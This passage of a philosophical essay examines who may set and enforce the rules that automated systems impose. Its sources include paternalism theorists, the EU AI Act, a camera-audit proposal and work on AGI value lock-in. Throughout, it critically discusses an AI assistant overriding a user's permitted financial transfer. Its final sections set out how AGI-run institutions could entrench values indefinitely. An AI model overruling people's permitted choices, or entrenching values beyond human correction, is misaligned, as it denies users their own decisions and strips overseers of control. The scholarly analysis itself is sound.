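In his 2017 article, Sunstein points out that making people choose because choosing is good for them can itself be paternalistic. He imagines Jones, who expects to choose a bad pension plan and wants a specialist to choose one for him, and Smith, who is too busy to compare health insurance policies. An employer or a machine that makes them both choose overrides their wishes for their own good. If they know best about their own lives, they may also know best whether choosing is worth their time.

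This is a problem for anyone who would use McCord's essay to justify a law against helpful engines. McCord doesn't propose such a law but tries to persuade people that they are giving up something valuable, which is what Mill thought outsiders should do. A Choice Engine could also let people choose how much to decide for themselves. Sunstein suggests asking them to choose but letting them skip the question and accept a default.

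He admits that deciding not to choose can also be a mistake. Someone may avoid the short-term effort of learning about pensions and be worse off for many years as a result. He also leaves open whether some decisions to delegate give away freedom instead of using it. A man who lets an engine pick his insurance has more time for other things, but if it also picks his job, friends and opinions, he may have few important choices left to spend that time on.

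Delegation also helps with the harder version of the test case, in which the man turned on the safeguard himself and now wants it off. *Positive Alignment* (2026), by Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". In consented guidance, the user authorises a system to align his immediate actions with his deeper goals. In technocratic imposition, somebody else sets those goals or enforces them on him.

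The distinction explains why the man's own safeguard is much easier to defend than one his bank imposed, but it leaves open how long his consent lasts. A sensible design would make him agree at the start on how he can cancel, for instance by asking twice with a week in between. He could then bind himself against a passing enthusiasm without giving the assistant permanent power over him if he changes his mind.

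### Was the choice really his?

On Joel Feinberg's view, the assistant should check whether the man's decision is voluntary, not whether it is wise. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he counts a choice as not voluntary enough if, for example, the person is ignorant of the facts, drunk, under pressure or badly confused. He asks for more evidence of voluntariness when the danger is greater or harder to reverse. An assistant that followed Feinberg would therefore question the man more closely about transferring his life savings than about buying a lottery ticket. But if his decision was voluntary enough, it would make the transfer, however high its estimate of the risk that he would lose the money.

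Feinberg would also stop the man from drinking antifreeze, because the man doesn't know what is in the glass, so the example doesn't support Conly's view over Feinberg's. She needs cases where we should stop people even though they understand what they are doing, and smoking is a much more controversial example than antifreeze.

Conly objects that Feinberg's account of involuntary action includes many acts we would normally call voluntary. In *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope similarly objects that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. An assistant would make the same mistake if it were designed to treat a person's refusal to follow its advice as proof that they hadn't understood it. It would then classify all foolish decisions as involuntary and overrule the same people a hard paternalist would.

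Designers can avoid this by looking for evidence other than the decision itself. The assistant could ask the man to explain in his own words what would happen to his money if the venture failed. It could check whether he is typing at three in the morning after years of banking at lunchtime, or whether a stranger sent him an urgent message an hour earlier. The check should also be brief, as it is for the person at Mill's damaged bridge. A one-day delay would stop many frauds and do very little harm to most real investors.

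These checks would protect people less than Conly wants, since some would pass every one and still lose everything. The assistant would also have to watch its users closely for signs of fear, drunkenness or confusion, much as a chatbot must to respond to people's situations instead of relying on lists of vulnerable groups. But the checks let the assistant help without first deciding how the user ought to live.

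### Options worth having

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that autonomy is valuable only if people use it to pursue worthwhile things, which requires enough worthwhile options. A government may therefore support good options and discourage bad ones, for example by subsidising theatres and taxing gambling. But Raz thinks that coercing people for their own good usually invades the autonomy it is supposed to serve, because it subjects their will to someone else's and, when it involves prison, also reduces their options.

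Raz would have reason to welcome a Choice Engine that told a buyer about good cars she had never heard of. He could be more suspicious of one that showed only "Best For You". The buyer might have forty models open to her but consider none except the one shown, so in practice she would have one option.

The assistant's refusal is a harder case for Raz. It blocks a single transaction and leaves the man free to do other things with his money, so it does far less damage than prison. If the venture were a fraud, he would lose nothing worth having. But a vineyard that will probably fail is risky rather than worthless, and many worthwhile lives include at least one bad bet. The refusal also subjects the man to the will of whoever set the assistant's rules. Raz has a separate theory about whether those people could have authority over him.

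### What evidence would change people's minds?

Conly would have to give up any restriction that failed one of her conditions. The most useful test of an assistant that overrules people would be a trial that randomly gave some people the assistant, some a warning or a day's delay, and some no help, and followed them all for years. If a warning protected people nearly as well as the assistant, her fourth condition would rule out overruling. If warnings did little and the assistant saved many people from ruin, Sunstein would have reason to move towards her view, since he also judges by welfare.

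Asking the overruled people whether they were glad wouldn't be enough. Sunstein wants people to be better off by their own judgement, but if McCord is right, an assistant can change the judgement people use to assess it. So the trial should also compare what happened to their money and whether they achieved goals they had written down beforehand. It should report mistakes separately for people with unusual aims, because an assistant that is right about most customers may be wrong about nearly all of the few who really want a vineyard.

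Testing McCord's prediction requires a different trial. It would have people use a Choice Engine for several years and then make similar decisions without it, and compare them with people who had never used one. If the former users chose as carefully as the others and could explain their reasons, that would be evidence against his claim that disuse destroys judgement. If they chose worse or gave up, Sunstein would have to count that loss among the engine's internalities. The trial should also include a version that makes users think first, since the experiment in Turkey suggests that it could do much better.

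Someone who thinks the decision belongs to the man won't change her mind just because the accuracy of the assistant's forecasts improves from 90% to 99%. But she might if she learned that he had misread the figures or that somebody had threatened him.

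## Who has the right to set and run the rules a machine enforces?

Suppose a retired engineer puts up a speed camera outside her house. It never makes a mistake, and the limit she has chosen suits the road. She sends every speeding driver a photograph and a modest fine, and gives the money to the local hospital. Drivers slow down, and fewer children get hurt. Still, hardly anyone would think they had a duty to pay her. If the council ran the same camera with the same limit, most drivers would accept that they had to pay, including those who thought the limit was too low.

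The engineer governs her stretch of road well but has no right to govern it. Better software can't give her that right, since her camera is already perfect. Likewise, even if years of trials had shown that an assistant worked well, the man with the savings would still ask who had put it in charge of him. Police officers and judges can usually point to a law that gave them their powers, whereas a company can start enforcing new rules on millions of people with a software update.

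### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz offers the best argument that knowing better can give someone the right to rule. On his "service conception", an authority's job is to help people do what they already have good reason to do. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he argues that Ann normally has authority over Bob if Bob is likely to do better by following her directives than by working out for himself what to do. "Better" is judged by the reasons that already apply to Bob, not by what Ann wants from him.

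A directive that passes this test replaces Bob's own judgement instead of being one more thing for him to weigh. Suppose a man makes the right financial decision six times in ten, and his AI assistant would make it nine times in ten. If he always follows the assistant, he will be right nine times in ten. If he follows it only when he agrees, he will decide as he would have alone and be right six times in ten. So he benefits only if he follows it even when he thinks it is wrong, which will sometimes mean following it when it is wrong.

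Raz's test doesn't require an authority to be elected, or even human. It also makes authority vary from person to person. Raz suggests that the government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs, because she knows more about them than its officials do. In this respect his theory suits a machine better than a parliament, because a machine could direct each person only on the matters they judge badly, while ordinary laws can't easily make such exceptions.

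Raz limited the test to cases where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself, a condition he set out more fully in *The Problem of Authority* (2006). A dating service might predict better than a woman could which man would make her happy, but that wouldn't give it authority over whom she marries. The test does apply to speed limits, because working out the safe speed for a bend oneself doesn't make anyone's life better. The man's savings fall somewhere in between. When he chooses between two pension funds, getting it right is mostly what matters, but deciding whether to risk everything on a vineyard is partly a choice about what sort of life to lead.

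The proviso doesn't list the matters it protects, so somebody has to decide what they are. If the assistant's makers decide which choices belong to the man, they are already exercising authority over him, and the assistant's skill at picking investments can't justify that authority.

Raz's test is also about directives, which tell people what to do and leave them to do it. When the assistant refuses to make a transfer, it gives the man no directive to follow. Perhaps he should have taken its advice, but that alone doesn't show that anyone may force him to follow it. A doctor, for example, may know best and still need her patient's permission to operate.

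### Why experts are not bosses

The American political philosopher David Estlund has a short answer to people who claim power because they know better: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he uses it against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. John Danaher, who thinks moral freedom is only a catalyst for other goods, reconstructs the case for epistocracy. As Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

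1. Some public decisions are better than others, by standards that don't depend on how anyone reached them.
2. In any society, some people are better than the rest at telling which decisions meet those standards.
3. If so, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the power.
4. Power should therefore go to those who know most.

Someone who wants a machine to rule can reuse the argument for rule by the wise few, replacing the few with the machine.

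Estlund accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them, but he denies that this gives those people the right to decide. In his view, a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. They may also suspect that any group of experts shares biases that nobody has noticed yet. If only university graduates could vote, for example, the electorate would be better educated but also richer, and the harm from its blind spots about poverty might outweigh the benefit of its education.

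That objection is weaker against a forecast than against a rule. A fair trial could show which of two systems better predicts where cars will crash, and few reasonable people would dispute the result. But setting a speed limit also means deciding how much delay is worth accepting to prevent an injury, and no trial can show that the software's makers should make that decision for everyone.

Estlund doesn't think authority always depends on actual consent. In his example, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured after a plane crash, and he refuses to take orders from her. Estlund argues that because it is wrong of him to refuse, his refusal doesn't count and she has authority over him anyway. A defender of the murder blocker could say the same about an attacker who refuses to be stopped. But the attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends with it.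 A blocker that watched a whole city for years would need standing rules about what counts as an attack, whom to watch and what to record, and an emergency doesn't determine who should write them.

### Decisions people can't follow

Danaher worries about "algocracy", his name for systems of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in them. The term covers even a tax office that uses software to choose whom to audit; he isn't predicting that computers will seize power. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand how they were made. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder.

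This is separate from any complaint about privacy, because a person may have agreed to every use of their data and still face a decision that nobody can explain to them.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, some of which put each new item wherever there is shelf space. The workers know that this saves room and time, but none of them could find anything without a computer to plot the route. Danaher fears that public institutions will likewise drift from programs that officials can understand to programs that they can't.

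Danaher argues that taxpayers need to know more than that the software picks out likely evaders, because respecting people as equals means letting them examine and challenge the factors that led to a decision, though not every line of code. He sees three obstacles: trade secrets and official secrecy protect many programs, people often can't tell why a system that learns from data produced a result, and each new program usually runs on top of many older ones. Chatbots can now explain any decision in fluent prose, which they couldn't do when he was writing, but their help is limited because their explanations may not describe what actually produced the decision.

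Danaher's standard is demanding. Few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates, and most people rely on experts to explain the laws that bind them. Danaher accepts that we already defer to experts, but sees this as a compromise we should improve on if we can. A speed camera meets his standard better than much of the tax code does, since the limit is on a sign and the driver can look at the photograph. His argument is far stronger against the risk score that keeps John Doe off his flight than against the camera.

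Danaher also admits that opaque systems may have advantages, including some unrelated to accuracy. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities from the unconscious bias of officials. He suggests that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that would rather keep officials who are biased in its favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, since programmers can build their own biases into a system, but it leads him to treat opacity as one drawback among several rather than a reason to dismantle every opaque system.

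### What power is for, how it is used, and by whom

Raz and Estlund both write about rulers who tell people what to do. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that this focus leaves out the kind of power machines are best at exercising. He first made this argument in *Lecture I* (Lazar, 2024) and then published it in a philosophy journal as *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2025). The "Algorithmic City" is his name for the relationships people conduct through computer systems such as social media, online marketplaces, messaging apps and chatbots.

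Most laws set limits and leave people to deal with one another directly. Lazar compares such laws to the banks that guide a river, an image from the American philosopher John Dewey. A platform is more like the bonds between the water's molecules, because every interaction passes through it and its designers determine what people can do to each other there. In Meta's virtual world, each user's avatar has a boundary that other avatars can't cross. Meta could have forbidden groping and punished offenders, but it removed the option. Lazar calls this pre-emptive power. It includes what Brownsword calls technological management, as well as choices about which options to create and which to make easy or tiresome for a particular user.

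Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world where people spend most of their time and where the designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there forces anyone to do anything, and nobody obeys, since nobody could disobey. People could still ask who gave the designers the right to decide what was possible. That question wouldn't arise if authority were only the right to make laws and compel people to follow them. Lazar concludes that the basic question is who has the right to govern, where governing means settling a community's rules, putting them into practice and, if necessary, enforcing them. People owe a rightful ruler a duty not to obstruct that work, but not necessarily a duty to obey, since in some systems there is nothing to obey.

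Lazar thinks anyone who governs must be able to justify what the power is for, how they use it and why they are the ones to use it. The engineer with the camera has a good purpose and fair methods, but she can't justify being the one to use the power. Lazar's own example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. He thinks its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But it has its power only because the company decided to create it, and Lazar thinks power over a community has to come from the community, through democratic procedures.

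*Algorithms and the justification of power* (MacInnes), an account of a seminar Lazar gave in Toronto, reports his reply to the argument that a company may enforce its rules because users agreed to them. He says these systems have become too important in daily life for most people to refuse them, and those who do refuse still have to live in a society that the systems have changed. He also objects to the argument that dissatisfied users can move to a competitor, because he thinks it would let badly run companies use well-run ones as an excuse. His answer is convincing for a service that nearly everyone needs, such as the only practical way to pay rent. It is less convincing for a game, whose rules don't need democratic approval because a teenager who dislikes having her swearing rewritten can play something else.

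Lazar also thinks that machines make it harder for rulers to be neutral. Many liberals want the state to avoid taking sides between reasonable views about how to live, and it can often do this by not legislating. For example, no statute ranks dinner-table conversation by quality. A platform's designers don't have this option, because they have to decide which posts people see first, and any order favours some posts over others. They are also more implicated in what users do than a legislature is in what it doesn't forbid, since they supplied the means. Lazar observes that when designers try to stand back, the result is usually abuse.

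### Starting from the people governed

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen agrees with Lazar that platforms govern, but thinks he starts with the wrong question. In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (Jørgensen, 2023), her comments on his lectures, she argues that asking who has the right to rule makes the problem look newer than it is. She would first ask what options people need to avoid oppression. Any restriction on those options would then need a justification, whether it comes from a state, a company or a custom. This approach also covers cases where many people's uncoordinated behaviour holds a group back and no one in particular is ruling. Feminist philosophers have studied families and workplaces in this way for decades.

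Jørgensen points out that law has always used pre-emptive power too. Well into the 1880s, married women in the United States couldn't hold property in their own names. The law treated a wife as part of her husband's legal person, so no one had to catch and punish her for holding property. Cities do the same with objects when they fit armrests to park benches so that nobody can lie down.

She distinguishes options that exist only because rules create them from abilities that people have anyway. Marrying, having a credit record and scoring a touchdown all depend on rules, and whoever controls those rules can make them impossible for someone just by leaving that person out. Speech is an ability people have anyway, and it is hard to remove selectively, online or off. When the Chinese authorities suppressed criticism in 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and people online got past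 the filters by repeatedly posting the words for "good", "yes" and "correct".

This distinction helps us judge how much power a machine has. A bank transfer exists only inside a payment system, so an assistant that refuses to make one can block it completely. The same is true of John Doe's ticket. But people can kill or insult each other without using anyone's system, so a murder blocker would have to be everywhere at once, and an insult rewriter will always be a step behind people who invent new insults. The machines with the most complete power over people today may therefore be the ordinary ones that control accounts, tickets and permits.

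Jørgensen thinks Lazar overstates the neutrality of the law and understates that of platforms. She argues that a platform doesn't endorse everything people write by letting them post it, and that any street layout suits some residents better than others. She is right that neither physical cities nor algorithmic ones are neutral, although Lazar claims only that neutrality is harder to achieve online. She concludes that people have "a right to the algorithmic city", which includes appropriate influence over the rules that govern them there.

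But people who have a right to influence the rules will disagree about what the rules should be. They then need a procedure for settling the disagreement and somebody with the standing to run it, so they soon have to answer Lazar's question about who may govern.

### Can a machine be a master?

The kind slave-owner that Sparrow used against the God Machine comes from Philip Pettit, whose account of freedom explains why good behaviour by the powerful isn't enough. For Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, without being under the other's control. Even a kind master's slave has to hope that the master's mood lasts, and may flatter him to make sure it does. The slave would be free only if the master lost the power to interfere at will.

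Lazar doesn't accept this standard. He thinks it is impossible to remove every possibility of interference and undesirable to try, so he prefers to measure liberty by the risk of wrongful interference. Suppose a company could cut off any customer's account for no reason but is very unlikely to do so. Pettit would consider all its customers dominated, whereas Lazar would say they lose only a little liberty, though he would still object that they and the company aren't equals.

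Pettit doesn't regard all interference as domination. In one of his examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. That evening he asks for it back, and she refuses. She interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because she is acting on terms that he set and can change. The man's financial safeguard would work the same way if he could cancel it by asking twice, a week apart. Similarly, Pettit thinks laws don't dominate a people who share control of them equally.

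A speed limiter doesn't dominate a driver by itself, but the people who can change its limit might, depending on how they can change it. The driver has a share in the control if a change requires a public vote, but not if one executive can make it overnight. Lazar mentions that Mark Zuckerberg was able to have Facebook show billions of people less divisive political material. That may have been a good decision, but the users had no control over it.

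Publishing the rules therefore helps less than it might seem, because whoever publishes them may still be able to change them at will. Many companies publish detailed terms that let them do this, and a slave-owner who posted the house rules would have the same power.

The question is harder to answer when machines interpret their own rules. Lazar argues that an AI system itself exercises power when it makes decisions that its makers can't foresee or control. His example is an early version of the principles Anthropic used to train its Claude models. These principles drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. They overlapped and conflicted, and none was ranked above another. The model therefore had to work out how to apply them, and its users were subject to judgements that nobody at the company had made.

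For now, it makes more sense to say that the company dominates its users than that such a model does, because the company exposes them to decisions that it can't predict and that only it can stop. It can't excuse itself by saying that the software decided. Calling the model a master would be odd unless it had a will of its own, and whether any AI system does is an open question. A machine need not dominate anyone if it is bound by public rules that its subjects jointly control, but it stops being bound by those rules to the extent that it makes up its own interpretations of them.

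### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three of the bans directly concern how people's conduct is governed.

| Practice | What the Act prohibits | What the prohibition leaves out |
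|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did | Ratings that lead to neither |
| Manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour through hidden or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Open persuasion, and manipulation that is unlikely to do significant harm |
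| Live facial recognition | Police use in places open to the public | Searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; specific and imminent threats to life; terrorist threats; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

Even for the permitted purposes, police may use live facial recognition only if their country has passed a law allowing it. A court or an independent authority must also approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case the police can start at once, but they must apply for approval within 24 hours, and if they don't get it they must stop and delete the results. The prohibition on live use doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

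In Europe, Suzhou's civility code would probably have become illegal once running a red light affected someone's chance of a school place, though a fine for running the light would be legal. Police couldn't scan crowds for unveiled women, because none of the exceptions covers this. The ban on manipulation is narrower than many people would expect. A hidden technique that made people lose interest in bad films, as in Quong's example, would probably be legal because it does no significant harm, although Quong's objection was not about harm.

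Most of this concerns what power is for and how officials use it, though the requirements for a national law and a court's approval also bear on who may use it. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that the European approach still doesn't address who authorises algorithmic power. They object in particular to the idea that companies' worldwide compliance with Europe's rules proves the rules' moral worth. Meta, which received a €1.2 billion privacy fine in 2023, changed its practices, they say, because breaking the rules is expensive.

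They are right that people can comply with a rule without accepting anyone's right to make it. But it seems unfair to say that nobody authorised the AI Act, since an elected parliament and the member states' governments passed it. The complaint is stronger for people outside Europe, who had no say in European law but may find that a service has changed to suit it.

Mei and Broyde draw their alternative from Protestant political thought of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They hold that power over people must come from those people, through their representative institutions. Under their proposal, local bodies such as tenants' councils could accept or reject an algorithmic system within their own domain, and individuals could refuse systems that intrude on their conscience. A veto makes sense for tenants whose landlord wants face recognition at the front door, since they would have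 to live with it. It makes much less sense for residents who speed on their own street and don't want speed cameras there, because the pedestrians they endanger may live elsewhere.

### Reasons, appeals and audits

Since law depends mostly on people choosing to comply, its makers have to tell people what it requires. Lazar calls this an accidental virtue of law. Prevention by design works just as well in secret, so openness has to be a separate requirement. Anyone a machine stops should at least be told that it stopped them, which rule it applied and which facts it relied on. For a speeding fine, that means a photograph, the recorded speed and the limit. John Doe would be told the factors behind his risk score, with enough information about them to show that one was false or had nothing to do with him.

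An appeal lets him use those reasons. Danaher doubts that human review can keep opaque systems legitimate, because reviewers may not understand them either. If only a few specialists do, courts and citizens will have to trust them, and they will become a new group of unelected experts. The wrong tickets in New York suggest a more ordinary problem, that reviewers can make the same mistake as the machine. A useful appeal therefore needs someone who can consider evidence the machine didn't have and reverse what it did. The appeal must also come in time. A refund a month later makes up for a wrong fine but not for a missed funeral, so a machine that stops people from acting needs an emergency override or a person who can decide within minutes.

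Danaher also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to examine the systems that govern them. He worries that people would depend on whoever built the assistant, and would defer to it without understanding those systems any better. Both worries are reasonable, but someone fighting a decision they can't understand is probably still better off with an assistant than without one.

People can't appeal against abuses they never discover. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes a system of audits for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously, designed by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan. Each town would run its own AI behind a firewall controlled by an independent body called the Recorder. Before any result leaves the system, the operator has to declare which cameras it used, for what period and for what purpose. The Recorder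 checks the declaration against the legal rules and writes its decision in a log that is hard to tamper with. It never sees the footage or the results, so it can't misuse them.

It also can't tell whether the declaration is true. An operator could say that he was looking for a missing child and then follow his former wife. Fujii relies on unannounced audits to catch this, by comparing what operators declared with what they actually released. Those who lied would face public exposure, administrative penalties or prosecution. He wants the expected cost of misuse to exceed the expected benefit. If *q* is the chance that an audit catches a misuse, *s* the cost of the sanction to the operator and *b* what the misuse is worth to him, then:

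*qs* > *b*

Deterring a misuse worth €20,000 would take a sanction of more than €1 million if audits caught one case in fifty, or more than €100,000 if they caught one in five. Frequent audits therefore allow milder punishments. The formula works best for operators who want money. A mayor who uses the cameras to follow his opponents may value staying in office more than anything a court could take from him, and he may also have some influence over how often the auditors come.

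Zorz notes other limits of the system. An operator who bypasses the firewall leaves no record to audit. The operators might also gain control of the Recorder, so Fujii wants several parties to oversee it and suggests that a court might run it. And if a town adopts discriminatory rules, the Recorder will approve every request that complies with them. In Iran, a perfect audit would confirm that police used their cameras only for their declared purpose of finding unveiled women.

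### Acceptance, resignation and the power to switch off

Good audits can show that operators keep to the rules, but residents may still not accept being followed. Fujii counts a resident as accepting the cameras only if the resident says she accepts them, her reason is that they have done her no harm or have brought her some benefit, and she hasn't changed her routes, what she looks up, what she says or which meetings she attends. Someone who says yes because the cameras are impossible to avoid is resigned to them. The woman in Suzhou who expected to register for the civility code because she thought everyone ends up on such apps would fail this test.

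In an earlier experiment, Fujii put 11 cameras on streetlight poles and notified all 2,218 households in the area. Residents gave positive opinions, but he didn't measure whether they behaved differently, which is his own test of acceptance, so the experiment couldn't show that they accepted the cameras. He now proposes to measure this with anonymous surveys, and expects little avoidance as long as proper controls are in place. Surveys may miss some of it, because a man who has gradually stopped going to political meetings may not connect this with the cameras or, if he does, may not trust that the survey is anonymous.

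The test also needs adjusting for cameras that enforce rules. A speed camera is supposed to change how people drive, so a driver who slows down hasn't shown that he rejects it. The test should be whether people change behavior they are entitled to. If drivers avoid a road because a camera there reads every number plate, and some of them were on their way to a mosque or a union office, that is evidence that people don't accept the camera, even if crashes on the road have fallen.

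Unchanged behaviour is hard to interpret when people have no alternative. If cameras cover every street, nobody can take a different route to avoid them. Lazar argues that people show at least some minimal endorsement of a ruler when they could resist but don't, and that machines which remove the chance to resist also remove this evidence. This is one reason to want a switch. The other is that citizens may have no other way to restrain the people in charge once courts and elections have failed to do so.

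Who should be able to turn off the machine depends on whom it protects. The man with the savings should be able to turn off his own, after whatever delay he agreed to. European drivers can already switch off their speed warnings, although pedestrians might reasonably want a say in that. The murder blocker would fail if each resident could turn it off, because people planning a murder would do so. The public would have to control it, perhaps through a law that expires every few years unless an elected assembly renews it, within whatever constitutional limits bind that assembly.

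A town could use a public switch to find out whether its residents support the cameras or only put up with them. It could turn the cameras off in some districts for several months, publish what happened to crime and to attendance at public meetings, and then let residents vote on whether to turn them back on. Those who voted yes would be choosing the cameras after having lived without them.

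## Could automated enforcement fix a society's values for good?

Residents who vote to turn their town's cameras back on can vote against them a few years later, but Persson and Savulescu would not let people reverse the God Machine's most important rules. Irreversible rules could produce value lock-in, where one set of values governs a society for a very long time and is very hard to revise.

### An assembly that can't change its mind

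Harris asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu answer that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly and decide which borderline acts it should prevent and which it should permit. If people began committing a borderline act that was permitted often, the case for preventing it would grow stronger. But some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who haven't consented, would go on a permanent black list, and others would go on a permanent white list of permitted acts. The machine would interfere if assembly members were about to change the status of anything on either list.

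Because the machine changes people's minds without their noticing, a member could campaign for years to take something off the white list, win over most of her colleagues, and no longer believe in the change by the morning of the vote. The record would show that the reformers lost a free vote. Neither the voters nor the next assembly could tell whether the proposal had failed on its merits. The machine would protect people from murderers, but it would also prevent later generations from overturning the opinions of whoever wrote the lists.

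Persson and Savulescu admit that this limits democracy, but reply that democracy is fallible, since Germany "democratically elected" Hitler in 1933. But President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, and his party never won a majority in a free election. A better example from the same year is the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. Parliament passed it by 444 votes to 94, after the government had kept the Communist members away by arresting them or forcing them into hiding. Elected assemblies can make terrible decisions, and a machine that blocked killing and torture would have stopped much of what followed.

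A ban on killing and torturing the innocent is also about as safe as a moral judgement can be, but it is harder to say exactly what the ban covers. People disagree about whether a doctor may end the life of a dying patient who can no longer speak, and whether bombing an arms factory counts as killing the innocent people who live next door. The machine would have to settle on one reading, and the assembly couldn't correct it. Harris didn't address the assembly proposal in his rejoinder, but his worry that the machine might reason its way into a moral error becomes more serious if the machine can also stop anyone from overruling it.

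The white list is riskier still, and Persson and Savulescu give no examples of what would be on it. An English white list drawn up in 1900 would probably have included sex between a husband and wife whether or not she consented, because English law didn't recognise rape within marriage as a crime until 1991. Few people at the time would have found this entry controversial.

### What a longer life does for good and bad rules

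A bad rule with a 5% chance of repeal each year lasts 20 years on average, because the average life is one divided by the yearly chance. If its defenders cut that chance to 1%, the average rises to 100 years.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Average life | Chance of surviving 50 years | Chance of surviving 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 8% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 years | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 95% | 90% |

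The same arithmetic protects a good rule, so whether to entrench a rule depends on how sure one is of it. Suppose a good rule does *G* units of good each year, a bad one does *B* units of harm, and *q* is the probability that this rule is good. Cutting the chance of repeal from 5% to 1% adds 80 years either way, so it is worth doing if:

80*qG* > 80(1 − *q*)*B*, which means *q* > *B*/(*G* + *B*)

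If a bad rule would do as much harm as a good one would do good, better than even odds that the rule is good are enough. If a bad rule would do nine times as much harm, one should be more than 90% sure that the rule is good.

This assumes that later generations are as likely to repeal a good rule as a bad one. If they are more likely to repeal bad rules, entrenchment looks worse. Suppose that each year they would have a 5% chance of repealing a bad rule and a 1% chance of repealing a good one, and entrenchment cuts both chances to 0.5%, so that every rule lasts 200 years on average. Entrenchment then adds an average of 100 years to a good rule's life and 180 to a bad one's. Even with equal stakes, one would have to be more than 64% sure that a rule is good to justify entrenching it. If later generations are more likely to repeal good rules, with the two rates swapped, the threshold falls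 to about 36%.

Persson and Savulescu therefore need to be right both about murder and about future assemblies being worse judges than the people who write the lists. Some assemblies are worse, as 1933 shows, but the people who write the lists could be just as bad. And a mistake in an irrevocable rule does harm for as long as the machine runs.

### How long could a machine keep a rule in force?

No government has ever been able to promise that a rule would last forever. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list what has usually ended regimes: foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and revolt from within. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any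 particular human, could remove all these causes. Their argument has three steps:

1. AGI could preserve complicated values exactly. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a new moral problem, but people could question a stored AI mind about one.
2. Institutions could hand all their essential work to AI systems that share those values. If a system might have drifted, the institution could start up an untouched copy of the original and ask what it would do.
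3. An institution that dominated the world militarily and economically could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill applies the second step to a constitution. A dominant power would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, give it control over military and police robots, and store copies of the AGI in several places. Anyone unsure what the constitution required could restart the original AGI and consult it. He compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

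Much of this preservation relies on redundancy. If each of three copies makes a given error 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001%. Independence matters here, as it did in New York, where the bus cameras and reviewers may have relied on the same faulty map. If all the copies misread the constitution in the same way, the majority vote will preserve the misreading.

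Finnveden and colleagues conclude that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is possible, not that it is likely. They are least sure of the second step, because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably share a given set of values, and they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long by accepting complete stagnation. In the extreme, it could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would end progress in philosophy.

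Some of the steps may achieve less than they seem to. MacAskill thinks death has made it harder for values to become entrenched, and that moral progress may need new generations who grow up without too much pressure to share their parents' views. But Finnveden and colleagues mention a then-unpublished analysis in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways.

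The million-year scenario depends on technology that doesn't exist and a degree of global agreement that has never existed. Weaker entrenchment would still be serious. If a single government used machines to cut the yearly chance of repealing a bad rule from 5% to 1%, many people would live under that rule for their whole lives.

### Laws that nobody can break

A legislature may be free to repeal a law and still not do it. In 1879 Connecticut made it a crime to use contraceptives. When a doctor and several patients challenged the law, the US Supreme Court dismissed their case in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961). The state had almost never prosecuted anyone, and drugstores sold contraceptives openly, so the court saw no real dispute to settle.

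A few months later Estelle Griswold, who ran the state's Planned Parenthood League, and Lee Buxton, a doctor at Yale, opened a birth control clinic in New Haven. Police arrested them within days, and a court fined them $100 each. They appealed, and in *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965) the Supreme Court struck the law down. Peaceful objectors had failed, and reform came only after two people broke the law and let the state punish them.

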